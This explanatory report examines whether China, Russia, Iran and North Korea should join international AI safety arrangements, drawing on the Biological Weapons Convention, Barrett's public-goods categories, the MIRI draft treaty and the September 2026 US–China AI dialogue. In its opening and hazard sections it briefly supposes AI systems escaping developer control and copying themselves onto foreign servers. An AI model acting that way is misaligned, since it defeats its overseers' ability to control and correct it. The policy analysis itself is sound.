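# Including adversarial and sanctioned states in international AI safety arrangements

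## Which states are at issue, and where do they stand in AI safety arrangements now?

Since about 2023, governments have been trying to agree on ways to reduce the worst risks of advanced AI, such as large cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and systems that escape their developers' control. Some of the resulting forums include states that the organisers consider hostile or have sanctioned. Others exclude them, and governments disagree about which is safer. Governments have faced this choice before in arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, has had hostile states among its members since it took effect in 1975, and it has never had inspectors.

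An AI safety arrangement is any agreement, forum or channel between states meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, whether or not it is binding. An adversarial state is one that another government treats as a strategic opponent, and the treatment is nearly always mutual. China and Russia see the United States as the adversary. Russia keeps an official list of "unfriendly" countries that includes the United States, Britain and the whole European Union, and China responded to American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

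A sanctioned state is one under legal restrictions on trade, finance or scientific contact. UN Security Council sanctions bind every UN member, while US and EU sanctions bind the people and companies that US or EU law can reach. A state can be adversarial without being broadly sanctioned, which is roughly China's position.

### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Western officials often name these four together, which makes them sound like a bloc. On AI they have little in common.

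China is the only one of these states that builds models near the frontier. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (February 2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the kind of development that could reshape AI governance. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with a copy can run it. By September 2026, some American developers were publicly expressing worry about being overtaken. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the danger that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead when he announced a precautionary slowdown that month.

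China's main constraint is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The country is under no UN sanctions, but the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to it since 2022. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chips, in which it was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending the administration's controls, so he may have overstated how far behind China is. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again that week to cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

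China has the most developed public position of the four. It issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should remain "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's own summary of the talks, Xi offered to continue a dialogue and to work jointly against the misuse of AI.

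Russia has capable engineers but no frontier model. Its best-known systems, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the search company Yandex, mostly serve Russian users. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies cut off legal supplies of advanced chips and sanctioned Sberbank. The UN Security Council has imposed no such measures, since Russia can veto them. Moscow wants AI rules to come from the UN and to respect national sovereignty, and it joined a July 2025 statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies that took this position. It has been less accommodating about rules that might affect weapons. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia is still in contact with Washington, however. On 19 November 2026 Vladimir Putin, Xi and Donald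 Trump held the first three-way talks between their countries' leaders. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) gives nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine as the subjects.

Iran's legal position is worse and more confused. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of earlier Security Council sanctions over its nuclear programme. These resumed in late September, but Russia and China deny that they are validly in force. American sanctions are older and far broader. By September 2026 Iran had also been at war with the United States. Its universities publish a fair amount of AI research and its government showed a prototype of a national AI platform in 2025, but it has no legal route to leading chips and nothing close to a frontier model. As a member of BRICS, Iran supports the same call for UN leadership. In arms-control forums its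 diplomats have for decades pressed for access to technology above most other demands. Iran cannot count on China's support for everything. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that after the September summit China joined the United States in saying that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

North Korea is under the heaviest UN sanctions of the four states. They date from 2006 and cover arms, most trade, finance and much scientific cooperation. There is no public sign that it can train a large model, and it matters to AI safety mainly as a user of other people's models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, with the wages going to the regime. North Korea has said very little publicly about AI governance,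 and its votes on autonomous weapons are the clearest evidence of its attitude.

### Who is in which arrangement

Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, over the objections of some politicians in its own governing party. Britain did not invite Russia, Iran or North Korea. China signed the resulting declaration along with the United States, the EU and some two dozen others. It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In February 2025 it signed the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Over the four summits, China has signed about as often as the United States.

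The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, has stayed narrower. Ten founding members formed it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the four states belonged. The network is a club arrangement, an agreement among a chosen group that others may join later if they meet its conditions. China set up its own counterpart body in early 2025. The network's name no longer includes the word "safety".

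States do not need an invitation to join AI discussions at the UN. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that member states agreed in 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is open to every member state, and its first full meeting was set for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's forty experts, who include Chinese and Russian specialists, serve in a personal capacity. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against. American officials had already rejected the idea of global AI governance at the UN in September 2025, and President Trump was still rejecting it when Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* on 19 November 2026. The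 United States is the reluctant party in this case, so inclusion is not only a question of whether Western states will admit others.

The longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons and take place under a 1981 treaty on conventional weapons, which China, Russia and the United States have joined but Iran and North Korea have not. The expert group holding the talks works by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 sessions, China, Russia, Israel and the United States together insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while a majority wanted to include weapons that injure people or damage property. States with advanced militaries shared an interest in keeping the subject narrow, whatever they thought of each other. After more than ten years, the group has agreed on some principles, including that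 humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, but not on whether there should be a new instrument. Its mandate expires at the end of 2026.

### The US–China agreement of September 2026

The United States has only one current AI safety arrangement directly with an adversarial state, China, and it is new and limited. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In early 2025, Kerry and colleagues called cooperation between the two countries "tentative and narrow". The current arrangement began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

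Those talks began as part of the trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of economic consultations, which had just taken place in the United States. The announcement, reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), did not describe what the negotiators discussed.

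Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week, and when the visit ended each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and that they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind, so the term does not refer here to machines that surpass people.

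China's State Council published almost the same three sentences, but with a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a channel for "AI incidents" and the next exchange "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the same month and the same plain term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said both sides agreed to adopt the new name, yet the Chinese government kept writing "AI". That difference is probably harmless. The difference between "by" and "in" is also small, although only the American wording would allow a meeting in October.

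Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In the same round of statements, the two countries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, openly acknowledged the gap and discussed what the November talks should cover. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told its writers that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. The post suggested that these might include common grades of risk, starting with what counts as a "major risk" or as serious loss of control. The governments would also need rules on which incidents to report,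 how quickly, with what information, and what consequences a government would face for staying silent. The post also called for more countries to have a voice. If taken seriously, the reporting rules would oblige governments to report incidents rather than just give them a telephone line for doing so, which goes much further than anything either government has agreed to.

The record of the follow-up is patchy:

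- On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible departments, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.
- On 10 November Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remarks.
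- On 19 November the two leaders met. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported. Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.
- On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, still carried a caption describing the next session as set for November.

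No report of a separate session of the dialogue had surfaced by 5 December 2026. The governments may have held one quietly, may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they promised, or may have delayed the session. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. The understanding on military decisions goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but the source for it is Bessent's account on American television, and AsiaOne's report of that account mentions no way for either side to check whether the other is complying.

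### Checking a promise

Verification means checking whether a state keeps a commitment rather than taking its word for it. States can do some of this without permission, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services to watch each other from outside. Arms controllers call these national technical means. A satellite photograph can show a new data centre and the power lines running to it, but not what the chips inside are computing.

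Finding that out takes intrusive verification, meaning access to the other state's sites, staff, records or systems. For AI this could mean inspectors in a data centre, devices that log what chips do, or outside testers with access to an unreleased model. Such verification exposes military and commercial secrets, and it has to be reciprocal. In *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, called reciprocity the "golden rule" of multilateral arms control: a government that wants to inspect plants in Russia or Iran must open its own plants on the same terms. Tucker was writing about vaccine factories in the early 2000s, but the owners of American AI laboratories would have the same objection to being inspected.

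Confidence-building measures require much less. They are steps states take to make their activities easier for others to understand, such as announcing a military exercise in advance. Under the BWC, the term means a yearly declaration that a state makes about its own laboratories, biodefence work and related matters. Nobody checks the declarations, and many parties do not file them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, and how far the comparison goes

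The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful or protective justification, along with weapons designed to deliver them. Its list of prohibitions does not mention use because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers that, but the parties have since declared that the BWC rules out use as well. Its 189 parties include Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, as well as the United States and its allies. No AI arrangement outside the UN has nearly as broad a membership.

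The treaty has no inspectorate, only a support unit of a few people in Geneva. A state that suspects another of a violation has two options. Under Article V, the parties commit to consulting one another and cooperating to solve any problem, either privately or in a formal meeting of all parties. Under Article VI, a state may take a complaint to the UN Security Council and ask for an investigation. Tucker called the Article VI route "ineffective", and the veto is enough to support that judgment, because China, Russia and the United States can each block an investigation of themselves or any state they choose to protect.

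Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Developing countries have treated this exchange as something they are owed in return for restraint, and Iran has argued this forcefully. The same argument applies easily to AI, where the goods would be chips and models.

The convention is a useful comparison for the debate among AI diplomats because it has included hostile states for half a century without giving anyone the right to inspect them. Compliance is also hard to check in both biology and AI, for similar reasons. The agents that Tucker discusses have legitimate uses in vaccines, research and medicine, so a judgment about compliance can depend on intent. Small amounts of a pathogen are militarily significant, and a modern plant can flush its tanks and pipes clean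 within hours, before inspectors arrive. Similarly, an AI model that helps a chemist design a drug may help someone else design a poison, a copy of its weights fits on a portable drive, and an operator can delete the logs. The two fields also overlap. Kerry and colleagues give the example of AI that predicts how proteins fold, which is used in drug discovery and could also be used in a weapons programme.

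The BWC differs from an AI safety arrangement in what it forbids. It bans a kind of weapon that almost every government had already disowned. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it saw little military use for them alongside its nuclear arsenal. No leading power thinks that way about AI. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News, and China's leaders treat the technology as central to their economy. An AI safety arrangement would therefore have to limit an activity that every party means to continue and expand, and no limit would be as clear as the line between having an anthrax bomb and not having one. A state's compliance with the BWC may show only that it did not much want the weapon, so it is weak evidence that the same state would accept burdensome limits on AI.

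Training a frontier AI model may be easier to detect than a secret biological programme, which can be hidden in a building that looks like a brewery. Training takes enormous numbers of chips from a handful of manufacturers and enough electricity to supply a city, and outsiders can measure some of this without the state's cooperation. This advantage ends when training does, because the danger then lies in the finished model, a file that is easy to hide.

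## What is the case for including hostile states?

The simplest argument for including hostile states is that keeping a state out of an AI safety arrangement does not reduce its ability to harm other countries. A finished model can cross a border as easily as any other file, and so can much of the harm it does. A cyberattack from one country can shut hospitals in another, and an epidemic can spread beyond the country where it began. The people who make this argument most forcefully are those who expect the worst harm.

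The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if built with present methods. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt work towards it. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These were rough guesses in late 2025, but whatever the exact numbers, a halt is useful only until the fastest developer outside it catches up.

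Someone therefore has to stop the outsider, but inviting it in is only one way to do that. In an essay on countries that stay out of the treaty, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that many of the problems they pose are moot "if they simply don't have the chips". North Korea cannot train a frontier model whether or not it joins. It can misuse other people's models, as its remote workers did with Claude, but Anthropic caught them without any agreement with Pyongyang. The argument supports including a state only if others cannot stop it from outside and it might change course in return for something. China fits that description much better than North Korea does.

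Restrictions can also push work to countries outside an agreement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical. A country outside the agreement could gain a great deal by attracting a few of those people. The researchers also worry that a member state could secretly move forbidden research to a laboratory in a non-member state. Another of their worries is that companies in non-member states, without the costs of following safety rules, would undercut companies in member states and then lobby their own governments against joining.

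The risk that researchers will move to countries outside the agreement is real, but it comes mostly from states that are not hostile. Researchers fleeing an American or Chinese rule are unlikely to choose Iran or North Korea, and Russia lost many of its own programmers after it invaded Ukraine. They are more likely to choose a rich, neutral state with cheap electricity and legal access to chips, such as one of the Gulf monarchies, and few people object to including those states. Governments can also restrict what their own citizens do abroad. Under the MIRI draft, each member would forbid its citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world, and it would not need the consent of the country where the research takes place.

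### Which states does each hazard require?

Whether an arrangement needs to include a state depends on how much damage that state can do to the others' efforts from outside, which varies with the hazard. The economist Scott Barrett, who studies global public goods, has developed a way to sort such problems. These goods benefit every country once anyone provides them, and one country's use leaves no less for the others. Each government is therefore tempted to let others pay, and no authority can tax states the way a state taxes its citizens.

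In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett argued that these goods need different remedies because countries supply them in different ways. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) developed the sorting further. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, gives a plain account of it, and AI Impacts (2016), a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, reproduced the full scheme. Four of its categories matter here:

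- A single best effort needs only one capable country or group. If one country deflects an asteroid, everybody is safe.
- A weakest-link good depends on the least effective participant. Polio is not gone until it is gone everywhere.
- An aggregate effort is the sum of what all countries do. Monaco's greenhouse gas emissions barely affect the climate, so a climate agreement can survive without Monaco.
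- Mutual restraint comes from countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons.

If one country would gain more from a good than the good costs, it will probably pay for the good alone, without any agreement, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If no single country would gain that much but all countries' gains together exceed the cost, they have to coordinate. Coordination is hardest when each country would rather break the rule while the others keep it. The others then have to threaten punishment, and Barrett shows that such threats become less believable as the number of members grows. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one of them stops, the other will stop too, because it has little reason to carry on alone. But when the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the remaining countries went ahead without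 it, since abandoning their own cuts would have hurt them as well.

In 2016, AI Impacts applied the scheme to superintelligence, classifying the technical problem of making it safe as a single best effort and avoiding a race between governments as mutual restraint. It did not ask which states each task required, so the answers below are inferred from what the four states can do now.

A thief needs only one badly guarded copy of a model's weights, so protection against theft depends on the least secure of the organisations that hold weights worth stealing. Most of these organisations are in the United States and China. China's security standards matter to the United States if a Chinese company keeps secret a model about as strong as the best American ones, because a thief could steal either. If the company publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, there is nothing to steal. Russia, Iran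 and North Korea matter mainly as possible thieves. They could promise not to steal weights, but an American laboratory would be unwise to relax its security in return.

The case for including every state is strongest for AI-assisted pathogen design. Someone who wants help making a dangerous virus will look for the least protected model that is good enough, then for a DNA supplier that does not check orders. China is essential because its companies publish strong models and it has a large biotechnology industry. Russia and Iran have trained biologists and working laboratories, so a screening rule that left them out would have gaps. Leaving out North Korea would also create a gap, although outsiders could not tell whether it was applying the rule if it joined. All four have already promised under the Biological Weapons Convention not to make biological weapons, so an AI arrangement could add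 rules on models and DNA orders without first settling which states belong.

Preventing a race to train stronger models requires mutual restraint among the states that can compete. For now those are the United States and China, but more states could join them as training comes to require less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. By their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do 10²⁴ operations in two years, so 160 of them, at a 2025 price of about $5 million, could do it in about ten weeks. Russia or Iran could plausibly smuggle in 160 chips. A developer needs more than chips, but an agreement between two countries would still work for only a limited time unless it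 also slowed the research that reduces the computation needed, or brought in more states.

Preventing loss of control of an AI system falls into two of Barrett's categories. Discovering reliable methods of control is a single best effort, since one country might do it and give the methods to everyone. Using them is a weakest-link task, since every developer whose systems are capable enough to escape must do so, and China therefore has to take part. The case for including Russia is narrower. If a system copied itself onto servers abroad, someone would have to call the countries hosting them, and Russia has far more data centres than Iran or North Korea. An emergency contact in Moscow would be enough for that.

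| Hazard | Type of good | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Weakest link among holders of valuable weights | Needed if its secret models match American ones | Not needed; possible thief | Not needed; possible thief | Not needed; possible thief |
| AI-assisted pathogen design | Weakest link among model publishers, DNA suppliers and laboratories | Needed | Needed for laboratories and DNA orders | Needed for laboratories and DNA orders | Needed in principle; almost impossible to check |
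| Race to train stronger models | Mutual restraint among states able to compete | Needed | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Loss of control | Single best effort to find methods; weakest link in using them | Needed | Useful as an emergency contact | Not yet | Not yet |

The claim that China should be included is therefore different from the claim that every state should be, though evidence for the first is often used to support the second. China is needed, at least conditionally, for all four hazards, while the case for the other three states rests mostly on biology. Barrett's point about punishment also favours the narrower claim about China. If China broke a two-country limit on training, the United States could credibly respond by resuming its own training. In a pact of 150 countries, Iran could cheat knowing that no other country would abandon the limit in response.

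### Shared dangers and the nuclear locks

Rivals can also fear the same dangers. An AI accident in one country might look like an attack to another, and a criminal group with a stolen model could use it against either country. The United States and China accepted a version of this argument in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Kennedy administration had applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons, a more dangerous technology, sixty years earlier.

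A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code that the weapon's crew does not normally hold. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons with NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces. American officials saw that similar locks on Soviet weapons would protect Americans too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American precautions in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet government would hear of them.

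The United States shared the idea of warhead locks and the reasons for having them, but kept the engineering secret. Detailed designs might have revealed how American warheads worked, or helped someone defeat the locks on a stolen one.

It is hard to say how much good this did. Podvig (2025), in a study of Soviet nuclear forces, writes that early Soviet weapons had no comparable blocking devices and that these came "much later". In the meantime the Soviet military relied on its chain of command, with units checking the codes in any order to use the weapons against codes the General Staff had given them in advance. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep officers from firing nuclear weapons without permission, so they might have adopted locks without any American hint. The delay also makes it unlikely that the speech had a quick effect. However, the gesture took little effort and required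 neither a treaty nor any Soviet promise in return. It is better evidence for telling an adversary about safety methods than for admitting it to an organisation.

The shared-danger argument is weakest when a government profits from the misuse. North Korea, for example, has little reason to help stop its own remote workers' fraud. Even a rival that fears accidents may use safety methods in unwelcome ways. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons can station them in more places, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably will also make it better at following a hostile government's instructions.

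### A right to ask, and a hand in the terms

Membership in a treaty gives governments the right to question each other about suspicious activity. By joining the Biological Weapons Convention, Russia and Iran accepted that another party may ask them about a suspicious laboratory. Scher and colleagues' draft would add deadlines. A government that received a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Refusing to answer would then be a breach in itself, even if nothing prohibited was happening at the site.

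Membership may also strengthen a norm. AI Impacts, following Barrett, points to the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, even against an enemy that had none, partly because doing so would damage its reputation. AI Impacts suggests that the powers able to build superintelligence might form a similar taboo, perhaps helped by a treaty among themselves.

But a norm does not always need members, since the nuclear taboo developed without a treaty in which the nuclear powers gave up the use of their weapons. North Korea's history provides evidence both for and against including hostile states. It joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and because it had accepted inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency could demand access in 1993 to sites where other countries' intelligence suggested hidden plutonium work. North Korea refused, and in 2003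 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. When it tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions even though North Korea was no longer a member of the treaty. Membership helped expose the programme but did not stop it, and the exposure depended on inspectors, which an AI arrangement would probably not have.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects AI governance to be a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and warns that governments dissatisfied with one can turn to another or create a rival. Wider participation on some issues can reduce this risk, so the paper calls Britain's decision to invite China to the 2023 summit prudent. It argues that some tasks suit bodies open to all states, but that others may be feasible only for a few countries with similar aims or the relevant technology.

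The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, is a good test of whether latecomers will accept terms set by others. It restricted trade with non-members, and Anomaly's account of Barrett credits those restrictions with solving the free-rider problem. But it took a change in terms as well as trade pressure to bring in China and India, which joined in the early 1990s after richer members had agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for the transition. Anomaly adds that the chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes, which made compliance much easier than it is for greenhouse gases. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no comparable substitute.

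Early inclusion also has drawbacks. Barrett observed that negotiators had to dilute the Kyoto Protocol to attract countries, and the United States stayed out anyway. Inclusion also does not guarantee loyalty. China proposed its own AI organisation less than two years after signing the Bletchley declaration. The argument for including China early still holds for limits on training, because terms that China rejected would not bind the main competitor. If Iran later refused the same terms, the effect on the others would be very small at present.

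### How the MIRI draft would draw outsiders in

Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join their agreement eventually, but they would not let every country set its terms. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so either could block a decision. Other parties could suggest amendments, but only the council could adopt them. All parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need inspectors' approval. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building.

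The main reward for joining is access to hardware. Under the draft, only parties could own AI chips in quantity. The agreement's technical body would normally approve chip sales between parties and refuse sales to anyone else. Chipmaking machines would be harder to obtain, even for parties, because a state might join, build factories and then leave. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and that richer members should give poorer ones technical help and share their costs.

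The team proposes that, besides withholding chips from countries that stay out, members ban imports of those countries' AI services and restrict supplies of raw materials for their AI industries. Economic sanctions and visa bans could follow. If there were credible evidence that any state, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the hardware or, as a last resort, bomb it. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would remain open to attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

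The drafters admit that political will for this does not yet exist. Even if it did, the incentives would do much less to move Russia, Iran or North Korea than a middle-sized country that trades with both the United States and China and wants to keep buying chips. Those three states already live under many of the penalties and have no legal supply of advanced chips to lose.

North Korea and Iran are awkward examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology, although Scher and colleagues cite them as good ones. The team concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, so Iranian leaders may doubt that joining another treaty would protect them.

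Rewards might work better on Russia, Iran and North Korea, but sanctions over disputes unrelated to AI safety limit what a coalition could offer. The United States and the EU would have to make exceptions to their sanctions before a coalition could offer Russia or Iran supervised computing power. For North Korea, the Security Council would probably have to agree as well.

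## What is the case for leaving them out?

People who would keep hostile states out of AI safety arrangements worry about offers of computing power, even under supervision. In the United States, their arguments in 2026 were almost entirely about China. Russia, Iran and North Korea hardly came up, perhaps because no Western government was proposing to invite them. Few of the critics objected to talking, but most objected to signing limits that nobody can check, or to giving China chips and other concessions in return for its cooperation.

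### What a rival could learn or take

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Theft is a reasonable worry. A month earlier the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). One common method is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one so it picks up some of the same abilities.

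McGuire made a fuller case shortly before the summit in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire puts China only eight months behind the United States and argues that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to close the gap. The main evidence is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, and China sent diplomats, who complained about American controls on chips.

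This supports a narrower worry than Blumenthal's. Diplomats without technical training are poorly equipped to collect technical secrets. They wanted a concession, and American negotiators can refuse it by keeping chips off the agenda, as McGuire recommends.

China's attitude may also have changed since 2024. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), pointed out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, gave a simpler reason to expect some good faith. He said the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

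Talks also carry information in both directions. Former American officials told Chow that a dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. And China can steal models and smuggle chips whether or not it joins a safety forum, so excluding it blocks only one possible source of leaks.

How big that leak would be depends on what the two sides do together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to sort safe kinds of joint research from dangerous ones. They considered four ways in which a government could lose by cooperating:

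- The work could advance the global frontier of AI, including its harmful uses. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as a safety technique and also made the models more capable.
- It could advance the rival in particular, by giving it knowledge or resources that it lacked.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, researchers may need to know the weak points of a country's networks.
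- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers.

Bucknall and colleagues then judged four areas of research against these risks. Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about an AI system or data centre, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. They rated the four areas as follows.

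| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

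Protocols are the safest area for cooperation because they record what everyone already knows, and drafting them requires no access to anyone else's AI system. Verification research is nearly as safe because it confirms a claim about a system without improving the system. The parties can also agree in advance on which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn how its security works, and a rival that helped write the verification software could plant a flaw that let it fake compliance. The suggested remedy for such flaws is to publish the code and pay outsiders to find them.

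Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also develop harmful systems, although the other partners might notice. Evaluations are risky because tests of dangerous abilities often include techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, which developers can also use to improve their own models. For example, simply telling a model to think step by step raised its scores on many tasks. Tests related to biological weapons or hacking also draw on specialists' secret knowledge, and joint testing may give a rival access to the model itself.

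These ratings are the structured judgement of 22 authors, who did not measure how much information leaked from past projects. They also did not estimate the benefits of cooperation, so a low rating does not mean the work is worth doing. Their case study is the United States and China, and some of them, including Singer, organise meetings between American and Chinese experts, which may incline them to find cooperation feasible. But the reasons behind the ranking are easy to check and do not depend on trusting China.

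The ranking puts sharing methods for testing advanced models, which Bessent expects the US and China to do in their current dialogue, among the riskier forms of cooperation. Comparing ways to bring out models' hacking skills could reveal a lot, though comparing how often models produce false or biased content would reveal little. The planned channel for AI incidents is safer, since it mostly requires the two sides to agree on what an incident is and what to report.

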